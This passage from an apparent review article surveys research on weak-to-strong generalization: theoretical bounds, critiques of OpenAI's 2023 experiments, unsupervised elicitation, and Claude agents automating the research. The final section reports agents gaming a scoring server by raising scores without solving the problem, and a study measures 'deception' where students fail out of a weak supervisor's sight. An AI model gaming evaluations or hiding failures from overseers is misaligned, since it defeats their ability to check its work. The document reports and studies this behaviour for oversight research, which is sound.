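They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, students may gain less from AI supervisors as both become more capable. The implications for human supervisors are less clear.

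### How training limits the gain

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived limits in both directions for classification tasks. Let *E*<sub>w</sub> be the supervisor's error, *E*<sub>s</sub> the student's error and *D* the disagreement between the two. All three are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. For some positive constant *C*,

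$$E_w-C\sqrt{D}\;\le\;E_s\;\le\;E_w+C\sqrt{D}$$

If *C* = 1, the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement *D* is 0.04, the student's error is between 0.10 and 0.50. If further training reduces *D* to 0.0025, the range narrows to 0.25–0.35. Fine-tuning works by reducing *D*, so it also reduces the student's maximum possible gain. The upper limit allows the student to be worse than its supervisor, so this theorem, unlike the misfit theorem, does not guarantee improvement.

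A similar limit applies to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. If the student and supervisor disagree by 0.0025, their calibration errors can differ by at most about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 2. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too.

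In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, Yao and colleagues trained students for longer so that they would imitate their supervisors more closely. The students' accuracy fell towards the supervisor's, and the largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest one, which had supervised it. But the students' calibration improved, because the small supervisors were better calibrated than the larger models.

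### Right behaviour, wrong answers

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), the third group from May 2024, were more pessimistic about plain fine-tuning. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* introduced the model that their later work on refinement also used. In this model, alignment changes how often a language model uses each of its ways of answering. The researchers assumed that a weak supervisor demonstrates the right way of answering, such as a persona, but gets the content wrong.

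They illustrated this by teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, with a smaller model, Falcon 7B, as supervisor. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on such replies learned the style but lost some of its ability. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it greeted the user like a pirate and offered no rhymes, whereas the original model had listed several.

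Somerstep and colleagues modelled plain fine-tuning as a compromise between the weak labels and the original strong model. Fitting the labels more closely passes on the supervisor's errors, while staying closer to the original model preserves its unwanted habits. They proved that no compromise removes both the errors and the habits if the errors are systematic. An alternative, label refinement, let GPT-3.5 answer the question about the film correctly while still talking like a pirate. Refinement also has limits, but Somerstep and colleagues later proved that another procedure reaches the desired behaviour given enough samples from both models.

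This pessimism is compatible with the misfit theorem. In the model of Somerstep and colleagues, the supervisor and student are both linear functions of the same inputs, so the student can reproduce every systematic mistake its supervisor makes. The misfit is then zero, apart from random noise, and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

### Fitting every label and still generalizing

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that a student can become almost perfectly accurate even when its supervisor is barely better than guessing. In the case they studied, the student can express all the supervisor's mistakes and fits every weak label exactly.

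Both models are linear classifiers with many more features than training examples. A single direction in this large space determines the correct answer, and the student's features emphasise that direction more than the supervisor's do. To fit a wrong label, the student can make tiny adjustments to a great many unimportant features, and these adjustments largely cancel out on new examples. The correct signal is faint in any one label but points the same way in all of them, so it accumulates. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The student's accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise in its final score:

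$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\right)$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. With too few weak labels, the student does no better than guessing. Above a certain number of labels, its accuracy approaches 100% as the problem grows. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the supervisor's mistakes if the labels greatly outnumber the features. They also proved that a model cannot improve by labelling data for a copy of itself that uses the same features, so the gain depends on the student having better features than its supervisor.

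The assumptions are strict. The features are Gaussian, and the correct answer depends on exactly one of the directions that the student's features emphasise. In practice, accuracy does not jump from guessing to perfection as it does in their analysis, and the researchers attribute the difference partly to their assumption about that direction. They argue that the analysis is relevant to linear probes and to fine-tuning that barely changes a network's parameters. It does not cover fine-tuning in which the network learns new features.

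### What pretraining contributes

Most of these theories assume that the student has good features. Two 2026 papers tried to explain how pretraining provides them and what fine-tuning then does with them.

Yao and colleagues, in their study of models saved during pretraining, represented a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A randomly chosen direction in such a space is almost at right angles to the correct one. For sufficiently difficult concepts, a student that starts there learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining, which they modelled as finding the direction in which the data vary most, can start the student much closer. Training on the supervisor's labels then moves the student towards the correct direction, up to a limit set by the supervisor's mistakes. The proof requires the student to start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction,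 depending on the type of network, but in simulations a start about 50 degrees away could be close enough.

With real language models, roughly the first 15 of 154 saved versions of Pythia failed to outperform their supervisor on preference data. When Pythia compared harmless and harmful replies, the accuracy of a linear probe on the pretrained model accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. Some relationship is unsurprising because both rise during pretraining, but probe accuracy also predicted student performance better than the model's ability to predict text did.

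Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed fine-tuning that changes the features themselves. Their student is a two-layer reward model, and the reward is a sum of several tasks that each depend on one direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small region of the space. The student generates examples mostly from the region for one task, a weak specialist in that task scores them, and the student trains on transformed versions of these scores. The number of training steps depends on the size of the small region rather than the size of the whole space.

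In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a region of 128, training with the weak supervisor took no more than 10,000 steps, and the student kept its features for the other task. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels had not finished after 20 million steps and had overwritten much of what the student knew about that task. The comparison gives the weak supervisor an advantage because ordinary fine-tuning used examples from the whole space.

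Awano and Suzuki's analysis explains elicitation precisely, but it does not quite prove that the student outperforms its supervisor in OpenAI's sense. The weak specialist's errors limit how accurately the student learns the specialist's own task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it learns that task and also keeps abilities the specialist lacks.

### Explaining the 2023 findings

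OpenAI had found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Lang and colleagues' theory can explain this if larger models treat paraphrases more consistently, which is plausible. The finding is harder to reconcile with the misfit theorem, because a larger network can express more functions and so might fit more mistakes. The two are consistent only if better pretraining makes a small model's mistakes harder for the student to express. Burns and colleagues had suggested something similar, but it does not follow from model size in any of these theorems.

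The bounds of Yao and colleagues best explain why stopping early helps. They show that a student that closely matches its supervisor cannot perform much better than the supervisor does. The misfit theorem doesn't address stopping early because it assumes that training has already found the best fit. The theorem in the 2026 pretraining paper predicts that improvement levels off, but not the decline that follows. Yao and colleagues saw that decline in their simulations, where the student's error slowly rose towards the supervisor's after long training.

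The poor results on ChatGPT preference data are harder to explain. The 2026 pretraining study supports OpenAI's guess that base models may not represent clearly enough which of two replies is better. Awano and Suzuki suggest that training on conversations helped because it concentrated the student on relevant examples, as their theorem requires. But preference data are not always difficult. The smallest GPT-2 model, trained on correct labels, scored about 91% on the harmlessness comparisons used by Yao and colleagues, whereas OpenAI's strongest models reached only about 72% on the ChatGPT data. People may disagree more about which ChatGPT reply is better, a possibility none of these theories addresses.

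### Predicting success without correct answers

People supervising a superhuman model would want to know whether it was more accurate than they were, without having the correct answers. Researchers can calculate misfit from the supervisor's labels alone, but it doesn't show whether the student has gained or lost accuracy. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. People can therefore read a misfit of 0.12 as a gain only if they already know that the student has the better features.

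The other predictors require correct answers directly. Lang and colleagues used these answers to separate correctly labelled examples from wrongly labelled ones, and Yao and colleagues used them to measure the accuracy of their probes. The similarity measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses correct answers to calculate the agreement expected by chance.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closest to predicting a student's performance without labels. It compares the main directions of variation in the two models' internal representations to estimate how much the student could learn that its supervisor cannot. The more there is, the further the student should fall short of its ceiling. This estimate can help researchers choose between supervisors, but ranking them does not show whether even the best student is accurate enough to trust.

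## Objections: does the analogy hold for superhuman models?

Having people supervise a superhuman model would differ from having a small language model supervise a large one, and some of the differences may make the 2023 results look too good. Burns and colleagues named two of them, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. Other researchers and commenters doubted that the weak labels were needed, asked how anyone would check the outcome without correct answers, or worried that a capable model might mislead its supervisor. A few rejected the approach altogether.

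### Copying human errors

A future model trained on a vast amount of human writing may learn to predict people's labels, including their errors. Burns and colleagues call this concern imitation saliency. GPT-4 tended not to copy a small model's errors, but that is poor evidence of whether it would copy human ones. sevdeawesome and the other AI Safety Camp reviewers thought the problem might get worse as models become better imitators.

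Burns and colleagues tested how much the results depend on how easy the supervisor's errors are to copy, by giving students artificial labels with different kinds of errors. In one experiment, they fitted linear classifiers to a mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce every one of the supervisor's answers. After training on 13,000 of the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

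The researchers then started from correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student did much better than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to a supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, which suggests it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

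They also built several sets of labels for the language tasks, all with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. Each set was wrong on a different group of questions:

- questions chosen at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least sure of its answer
- the questions that the strong ceiling model most confidently got right

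Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied enormously between sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but contained different errors. When the errors were on the longest questions, the student quickly learned to copy them. When the errors were random, the student often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak supervisor, the student often improved at first and then began to copy the supervisor's errors.

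People could plausibly make errors that a model would copy. For example, a reviewer who approves long programs because there is no time to read them to the end makes errors that depend on length, and a model could learn that pattern from very few examples.

The most extreme test made imitation trivial. The researchers added a sentence to every question telling the student whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, and asked what the student thought. PGR almost disappeared:

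| Training method | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 (±0.003) |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 (±0.108) |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. So the technique behind OpenAI's best-known result gives little protection if the student can easily copy its supervisor.

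The test exaggerates the danger, because a model that learns from people would have to work out what they think instead of reading it in the prompt. But this difference shrinks as the model gets better at predicting people. The best reply to the objection is that nobody yet knows how easily a strong model learns real human errors, and researchers could find out by training one on labels from people who often get the answers wrong, such as the children Burns and colleagues suggested.

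### Answers already in the pretraining data

Pretraining leakage means that the student may already have seen human-written material about the task in its pretraining data. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, in some form. If so, training on weak labels only has to bring out knowledge the model got from human writing. A superhuman model might learn its most important abilities without such a source, for example through reinforcement learning, and those abilities might be harder to bring out.

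OpenAI's own results fit this worry, since student models did best on the language tasks, whose answers were probably in their pretraining data in some form. But three kinds of task are too few to establish a pattern, and the tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers.

Burns and colleagues partly answered this with their image experiment, in which students recovered around half of the gap although their pretraining had included no category labels. This shows that a student's pretraining does not need to include the answers, but it is less clear that it shows what would happen with superhuman knowledge. A network trained on many photographs can learn to group pictures of one kind of animal by their resemblance, so the weak labels only have to name the group. Programs with a hidden security flaw may not resemble each other so obviously.

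The AI Safety Camp reviewers replied differently, arguing that leakage would not matter if people could solve alignment with their existing knowledge and, say, 100,000 years to work on it. An automated researcher would then only need to produce human ideas much faster and in far greater numbers. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's plan, which began with a "roughly human-level" researcher. But it sets aside part of the original question, since the experiments were meant to show how to draw out abilities that people lack. The reviewers also had no evidence about whether alignment could be solved this way.

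### Would prompting have worked as well?

If the student already knows the answers, it may not need a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks by prompting the model with either no examples or five correctly labelled ones, and comparing both with fine-tuning on correct labels. For SciQ, they asked the model to read a science question and an answer, then respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

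Prompting worked badly for most model sizes but improved greatly with size. For the largest models, prompting with five examples was about as good as fine-tuning on many tasks. Burns and colleagues concluded that bringing out what these models know about such tasks is relatively straightforward.

They then replaced the five correct labels with the weak supervisor's. Accuracy fell, so bad labels also hurt performance when they are used in a prompt. The largest students still did at least as well as they had after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally best.

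One early reader concluded from these graphs that if a prompt with five examples recovers most of the gap, the strong model does not need fine-tuning for the task, and the weak supervisor only brings out knowledge the model already has. OpenAI could accept the point about the supervisor, because it had described its aim as elicitation from the start. The more serious problem is that tasks on which elicitation is easy are a poor test of methods meant for difficult cases.

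When listeners at the December 2023 workshop raised the same doubt, Burns replied that prompting was competitive only with the largest models. He said there were strong reasons to expect prompting to break down in future, but he had no time to give them.

The paper gives two likely reasons. The first is why the team had preferred fine-tuning to begin with: they doubted that prompting would bring out knowledge no human has. Burns and colleagues also guessed that leakage had helped prompting more than fine-tuning, since a prompt works best when it resembles something the model has often seen. Both points are plausible, but the researchers left the guess about leakage for future work. Their results also raise a difficulty, because prompting was most competitive with very capable students, which are the reason for the research.

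The strong model without fine-tuning is a fair baseline for any weak-to-strong method, and a method that fails to beat it has elicited nothing, whatever its performance gap recovered (PGR). On the language tasks, the largest students trained with the confidence loss generally beat this baseline, at least when it was prompted with weak labels. On chess, where larger models did better even without fine-tuning, some students with very weak supervisors failed to beat it.

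### Checking a student without correct answers

OpenAI's researchers could notice such failures because they had the correct answers. People who supervise a superhuman model will not have them, and may not even recognise a good answer when they see one. The AI Safety Camp reviewers illustrated this with a 17th-century engineer who receives four technical drawings, one of a modern air conditioner and three of heaters, and has to choose the machine that cools air. The engineer knows nothing about refrigeration, so he would have to guess and would be right about a quarter of the time.

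The engineer could build all four machines and feel which one blows cold air, and people will be able to check some superhuman work by its results in the same way. But checking results doesn't help with a program that works perfectly until a hidden flaw causes serious damage, or with research whose mistakes show up only when someone relies on it. The reviewers also observed that experts often disagree even about research they understand. They had disagreed about how useful the papers on their reading list were.

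EleutherAI's results varied so much between datasets that success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. It therefore called for a "validation set" of examples from the real problem, with labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment.

Such labels would be hard to obtain. People could spend far more time on a few questions, or use AI assistance to answer them. But this would only produce labels for questions that people can answer with enough effort, so a student model could pass a test on those questions and still fail on all harder ones.

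Burns hoped to judge the generalization without labels by checking whether the training data determine how the student behaves on hard questions. One way would be to train many students that fit the training labels equally well and compare their answers to new questions. If the students disagree, some of them must be wrong, and people should not trust any of them yet. Agreement is less informative because, if predicting human opinion is what comes most naturally to a capable model, every student may learn to do that and repeat the same human errors.

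Burns and colleagues listed three other properties that researchers might look for without knowing the correct answers. A good student should be able to disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. The concept it learns should be natural to it, so that training doesn't have to change it much. Its answers should also be consistent, for instance when someone rephrases a question or cross-examines it.

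A student that imitates human judgment could easily be consistent, and imitation may come naturally to it. Disagreement with the supervisor is the most useful of the three signs, but an incompetent student disagrees too, so people would have to know that the supervisor was wrong. These checks can expose some bad students, but they don't show that the rest are good.

Another possibility is to measure the student's errors at model sizes where people still have correct answers, then extrapolate to larger models. Burns and colleagues asked whether this could work across many orders of magnitude of computing power. In their results, PGR rose with the size of the student on language tasks and fell on chess. Anyone extrapolating would first need to know whether the real problem is more like the language tasks or more like chess.

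The difficulty is probably greatest for questions whose answers people have no agreed way to check. OpenAI's plan assumes that people can align an automated researcher without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the automated researcher would probably have to answer such questions, and that people would not know whether it had succeeded. Another replied that it might not need to if people used it only for uncontroversial goals, such as longer lives. Leike had conceded in an earlier exchange that he was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research. He could imagine an AI writing a manifesto that was very persuasive and very hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks required solving many new philosophical problems.

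### Mistakes where the supervisor cannot see them

All of this becomes harder if the student has a reason to mislead. OpenAI assumes in its plan that base models will not have one, but its experiments could not test this.

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong student would behave well on questions its weak supervisor can answer correctly and badly on the rest. They called this pattern weak-to-strong deception. They trained the student on two conflicting objectives to create an incentive for bad behaviour.

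The main objective was harmlessness. The student had to predict which of two replies was less harmful, and it learned from a weaker model's labels on 4,000 comparisons. The researchers trained each student in three ways:

1. On the weak labels alone.
2. On the weak labels, with an extra reward for leaning further towards the harmful reply whenever the student already preferred it.
3. On the weak labels and on 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons of helpfulness, a goal that sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

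A student with a second objective makes some mistakes about harmlessness that it would not otherwise have made. The researchers wanted to know where these new mistakes fall. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is then

$$\text{deception score}=\frac{\text{new mistakes where only the strong model knows the answer}}{\text{all new mistakes}}$$

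If a second objective causes 100 new mistakes, and in 30 of them the strong model knows the answer but the weak model does not, the score is 0.3.

With GPT-2 and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores were higher when the student was more capable or the supervisor less capable. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained language models directly on the supervisor's preferences, without including its confidence in them. These experiments included Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

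Yang and colleagues regard any positive score as a sign of deception, because they think a well-behaved student should hold on longest to what it knows and its supervisor doesn't. But a student that made its new mistakes at random would also have a positive score. Suppose the strong model knows the answer to 60% of the comparisons, and the weak model doesn't know 70% of those. The critical group is then about 42% of all comparisons, and random mistakes would give a score of roughly 0.42. A stronger student may therefore score higher only because this group has grown.

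The researchers anticipated part of this objection. With GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, they found that the score grew faster than the critical group did, most clearly in the version with the extra reward, so the group's size does not fully explain the rise in the score. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

They did not rule out a simpler explanation. When the supervisor cannot answer a question reliably, its labels are wrong or uncertain, so they do little to keep the student harmless. A second objective will influence the student most on those questions, whether or not the student can identify them.

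One remedy they tried was to train students only on labels that were correct and confident. The scores did not improve, so bad labels are not the whole cause. But this filtering also removed all training on the comparisons the supervisor was unsure of, which left even less to counteract the second objective on those comparisons.

Yang and colleagues were more careful about students trained on the weak labels alone. Compared with students trained on correct labels, these students showed a similar pattern of mistakes, but the researchers acknowledged that errors in the weak labels might explain it. Much the same doubt applies to their main experiments. "Deception" is therefore a misleading name for what they measured, because they measured where the student made mistakes but not why.

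The result is still a reason to worry about oversight, because a student with conflicting objectives can fail mostly where its supervisor can't notice, and the consequences may be as bad as if the failure were deliberate. Developers nearly always train assistants to be both helpful and harmless, and these objectives can conflict. Bootstrapping was the only remedy that helped. When the weak model supervised an intermediate model, which then supervised Mistral 7B, deception scores were consistently lower, though far from zero.

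The contest between two teams that Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed would test more directly for deliberate deception. OpenAI's best reply is that it never claimed its plan could handle a scheming student. The plan starts from base models because they seem least likely to scheme, so it needs separate evidence that they don't.

### Rejecting the approach or improving it

Public criticism of the paper began within days, and much of it concerned how impressive the result was. Burns and colleagues had written that it was not obvious why students should outperform their supervisors at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, asked Leike whether the students were pretrained rather than trained from scratch. After Leike said yes, Yudkowsky replied that he found it obvious why they would outperform their supervisors.

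Yudkowsky gave the example of a supervisor whose labels are the truth plus random noise. A student that learns to predict these labels and answers with the most probable one will outperform the supervisor, and may be perfect. He thought the size of the improvement was hard to predict, but wrote that his "jaw would be on the floor" at a substantially different result.

Yudkowsky was right about random errors, as OpenAI's own experiment confirms. But a small model's errors are not random, and in the experiment with errors that students could copy, the students gained almost nothing. The outcome was also less obvious to others. When Burns asked his workshop audience what to expect, at least one listener seems to have guessed that the model would get worse. Yudkowsky's remarks were about whether the finding was surprising, not whether the experiments were worth doing.

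Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported the exchange in *AI #43*, asked around and concluded that the results were not impressive and should not change anyone's views much. He thought the paper was valuable because it turned an abstract proposal into a practical example that others could build on. But he was "deeply skeptical" that good properties would survive where they matter, as systems become more capable and situations less familiar.

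Some critics objected to the direction of the supervision. *AI alignment as a translation problem* describes alignment as people and AI systems adjusting their models of the world and looking for plans that both consider beneficial. It calls scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization "largely misconceptions" of the problem. A commenter on the OpenAI paper argued that it makes no sense for strong agents to learn the values of weak ones, and that people should instead learn how the stronger system understands the world to make better judgments themselves.

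Another reader answered that OpenAI was not really trying to teach a model the values of weak agents. This seems correct, because the supervisor's labels are supposed to indicate a concept such as truth, and the student supplies most of the content. The alternative, in which people learn about the world from a superhuman model, also runs into the verification problem, since they have to trust what the model tells them and would therefore need an honest model first.

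A broader objection applies to any experiment on models that are safe to experiment on. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, wrote that nobody could verify a clever technique by testing it on "AIs too stupid to kill us if the cleverness failed". If this is right, experiments in which small models supervise large ones can never provide the evidence OpenAI wanted.

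Leike and Hubinger accepted a weaker version of the point. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman, and Hubinger agreed that nobody had seen how well existing methods would work on systems smarter than people. Another commenter on Hubinger's post replied that developers already had fairly capable and very well-aligned models, which could monitor the next generation. This bootstrapping avoids one huge leap between supervisor and student, but it depends on today's models being well aligned.

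Most researchers who worked on the subject wanted a better experiment. Burns and colleagues asked others to remove the two weaknesses they had named, and to check whether reward models trained on weak labels remain reliable when developers optimize other systems against them. One group that had studied how to detect an AI system tampering with its sensors, as in the example of the diamond in the vault, considered its work a special case of weak-to-strong generalization. The group thought this narrower problem was more likely to be solvable, but agreed that a general solution would be more valuable.

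Leike came to think that OpenAI had measured the wrong things. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving, he described the underlying problem as a yes/no classification task for which researchers have no labels, only proxies for progress. He went through several of OpenAI's experiments, beginning with weak-to-strong generalization, to show what he called "all the mistakes we made of what we actually should have measured". He wanted a clean experiment that would compare all the competing ideas.

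## AI agents take up the problem

By 2025, few people were working on weak-to-strong generalization. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, estimated the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers. Its list of recent papers has only four entries and omits several, including Wu and Sahai's. Even so, the upper estimate is only about the size of the whole Superalignment team in July 2023.

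Collin Burns, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner helped write the 2023 paper and later joined Anthropic. Burns and Leike took part in a project there that did without the weak supervisor. Leike and Kirchner later helped set AI agents to work on the original problem.

### Doing without the weak supervisor

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on labels the models produced themselves. They regard this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which researchers ignore the weak supervision.

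A pretrained model that labels questions one at a time often does no better than guessing. The researchers' algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), instead looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives a set *D* of questions *x* with labels *y* the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labelled questions}\big)-I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "correct", and *α* sets the balance between the sum and *I*(*D*). Without *I*(*D*), the algorithm could give every question the same label, which would be very easy to predict.

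The search has four steps:

1. Give a few questions, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another question, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, switch to whichever consistent pair of labels scores best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

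The table compares Llama 3 models trained on different labels. The tasks were to judge whether a maths solution is correct (GSM8K), whether a claim is true (TruthfulQA), which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts was written by a man. Contrast-consistent search, the method Burns had published in 2022, also relies on consistency.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | Dataset's own labels |
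|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The dataset's own labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label is one human annotator's judgment. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so human labels could not have taught the model the ability it showed there.

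The TruthfulQA result is relevant to the worry about human simulators because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions. A set of popular errors could be as coherent as a set of truths, yet the labels were mostly correct. However, the questions may have been in Llama's pretraining data, which the researchers could not inspect.

They also built a task on which the method had to fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model could not infer, and ICM did no better than chance. A weak supervisor would be useful here, because even labels with many errors would show which poems people wanted. This is one answer to the Alignment Forum contributor who asked why anyone would prefer a weak model's labels to the strong model's own.

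In a larger test, the researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a version of ICM, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

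*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. A large model can fit a few correct labels in many ways, and in this account the preferred behaviour is the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. The account assumes that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generated the data. This assumption is reasonable for knowledge found in human writing but less so for knowledge that no human has.

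### Nine agents and one score

OpenAI had planned in 2023 to automate alignment research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tried to automate research on the weak-to-strong problem. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They built three yes/no tasks, each with a second test set that differed from the training data.

| Task | Source of training and first test set | Source of second test set |
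|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Is this maths solution correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competitions, 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task: plain fine-tuning on weak labels, fine-tuning on confident labels only, a simple form of unsupervised elicitation, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge. The best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

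Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store of code. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. The agents sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training.

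The comparison with people is uneven. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, and they only tuned existing methods. The April 2026 forum post *takes on automating alignment* says that people could have beaten the agents by running as many experiments. That may be true, but it would have cost far more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 800 hours would cost $120,000, excluding computing.

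People still helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, mostly versions of self-training, and reached almost three times the human baseline rather than four. More detailed guidance made the results worse. In preliminary runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did less well than agents that could run a small experiment before committing to a full one.

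### Estimating which labels are wrong

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It needs no correct answers and works as follows:

1. Ask the strong base model, before any training, which of two replies is better. Use several wordings of the question and show the replies in both orders. With three wordings, this gives six measurements of how strongly the model prefers one reply.
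2. For each comparison, record how confident the supervisor was, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varied, and whether it agreed with the supervisor's label.
3. Use these four features to estimate how often the supervisor chooses reply A when A is better, and how often it does so when B is better. The estimates are those that make the observed weak labels most probable.
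4. Combine the weak label with the strong model's own preference by Bayes's rule, which gives a new probability that A is better.
5. Fine-tune the student on these probabilities, re-estimate the supervisor's reliability using the student's predictions, and calculate new labels. Do this twice.

An invented example shows the effect of the fourth step. Suppose the strong model gives A a probability of 0.7, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor chooses B in 10% of similar cases where A is better and in 90% of those where B is better, the new probability of A is

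$$\frac{0.7\times 0.1}{0.7\times 0.1+0.3\times 0.9}\approx 0.21$$

and the student learns that B is probably better. If the supervisor is nearly guessing in such cases, with figures of 40% and 60%, the result is about 0.61 and the label becomes A. OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss, by contrast, gave the student's own answer the same weight on every question.

The third step is the weak point. When the two models disagree, the data doesn't show which is wrong, so the method relies on the strong model's initial preferences being fairly good.

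Other successful methods also built on familiar ideas. One used contrast-consistent search to find a "truth" direction in the student's activations, then gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with it, and reached a PGR of 0.93. Another, Overlap Density, kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representations, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this method "alien", but its name recalls the "overlap" examples that Shin, Cooper and Sala described in 2024.

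### Other tasks and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much poorer for code.

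A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers found that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Burns and colleagues had tentatively given a similar explanation for OpenAI's poor results on ChatGPT preference data. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences badly, since they had the model answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

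The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said the results had "vanished in production", which is a little strong for a single trial of a single method. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it was the one that estimates label errors, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 has apparently not been tested at production scale.

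### What a PGR of 0.97 means

On the chat task, the student did almost as well as the same model trained on correct labels. Plain fine-tuning had left much of the student's knowledge unused on this task, though EleutherAI had suspected the opposite about its own tasks.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so fit their methods to the test. They also sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem, though the researchers disqualified any such entries they found. The 0.94 on mathematics is more reassuring, because the agents had developed that method on a different task.

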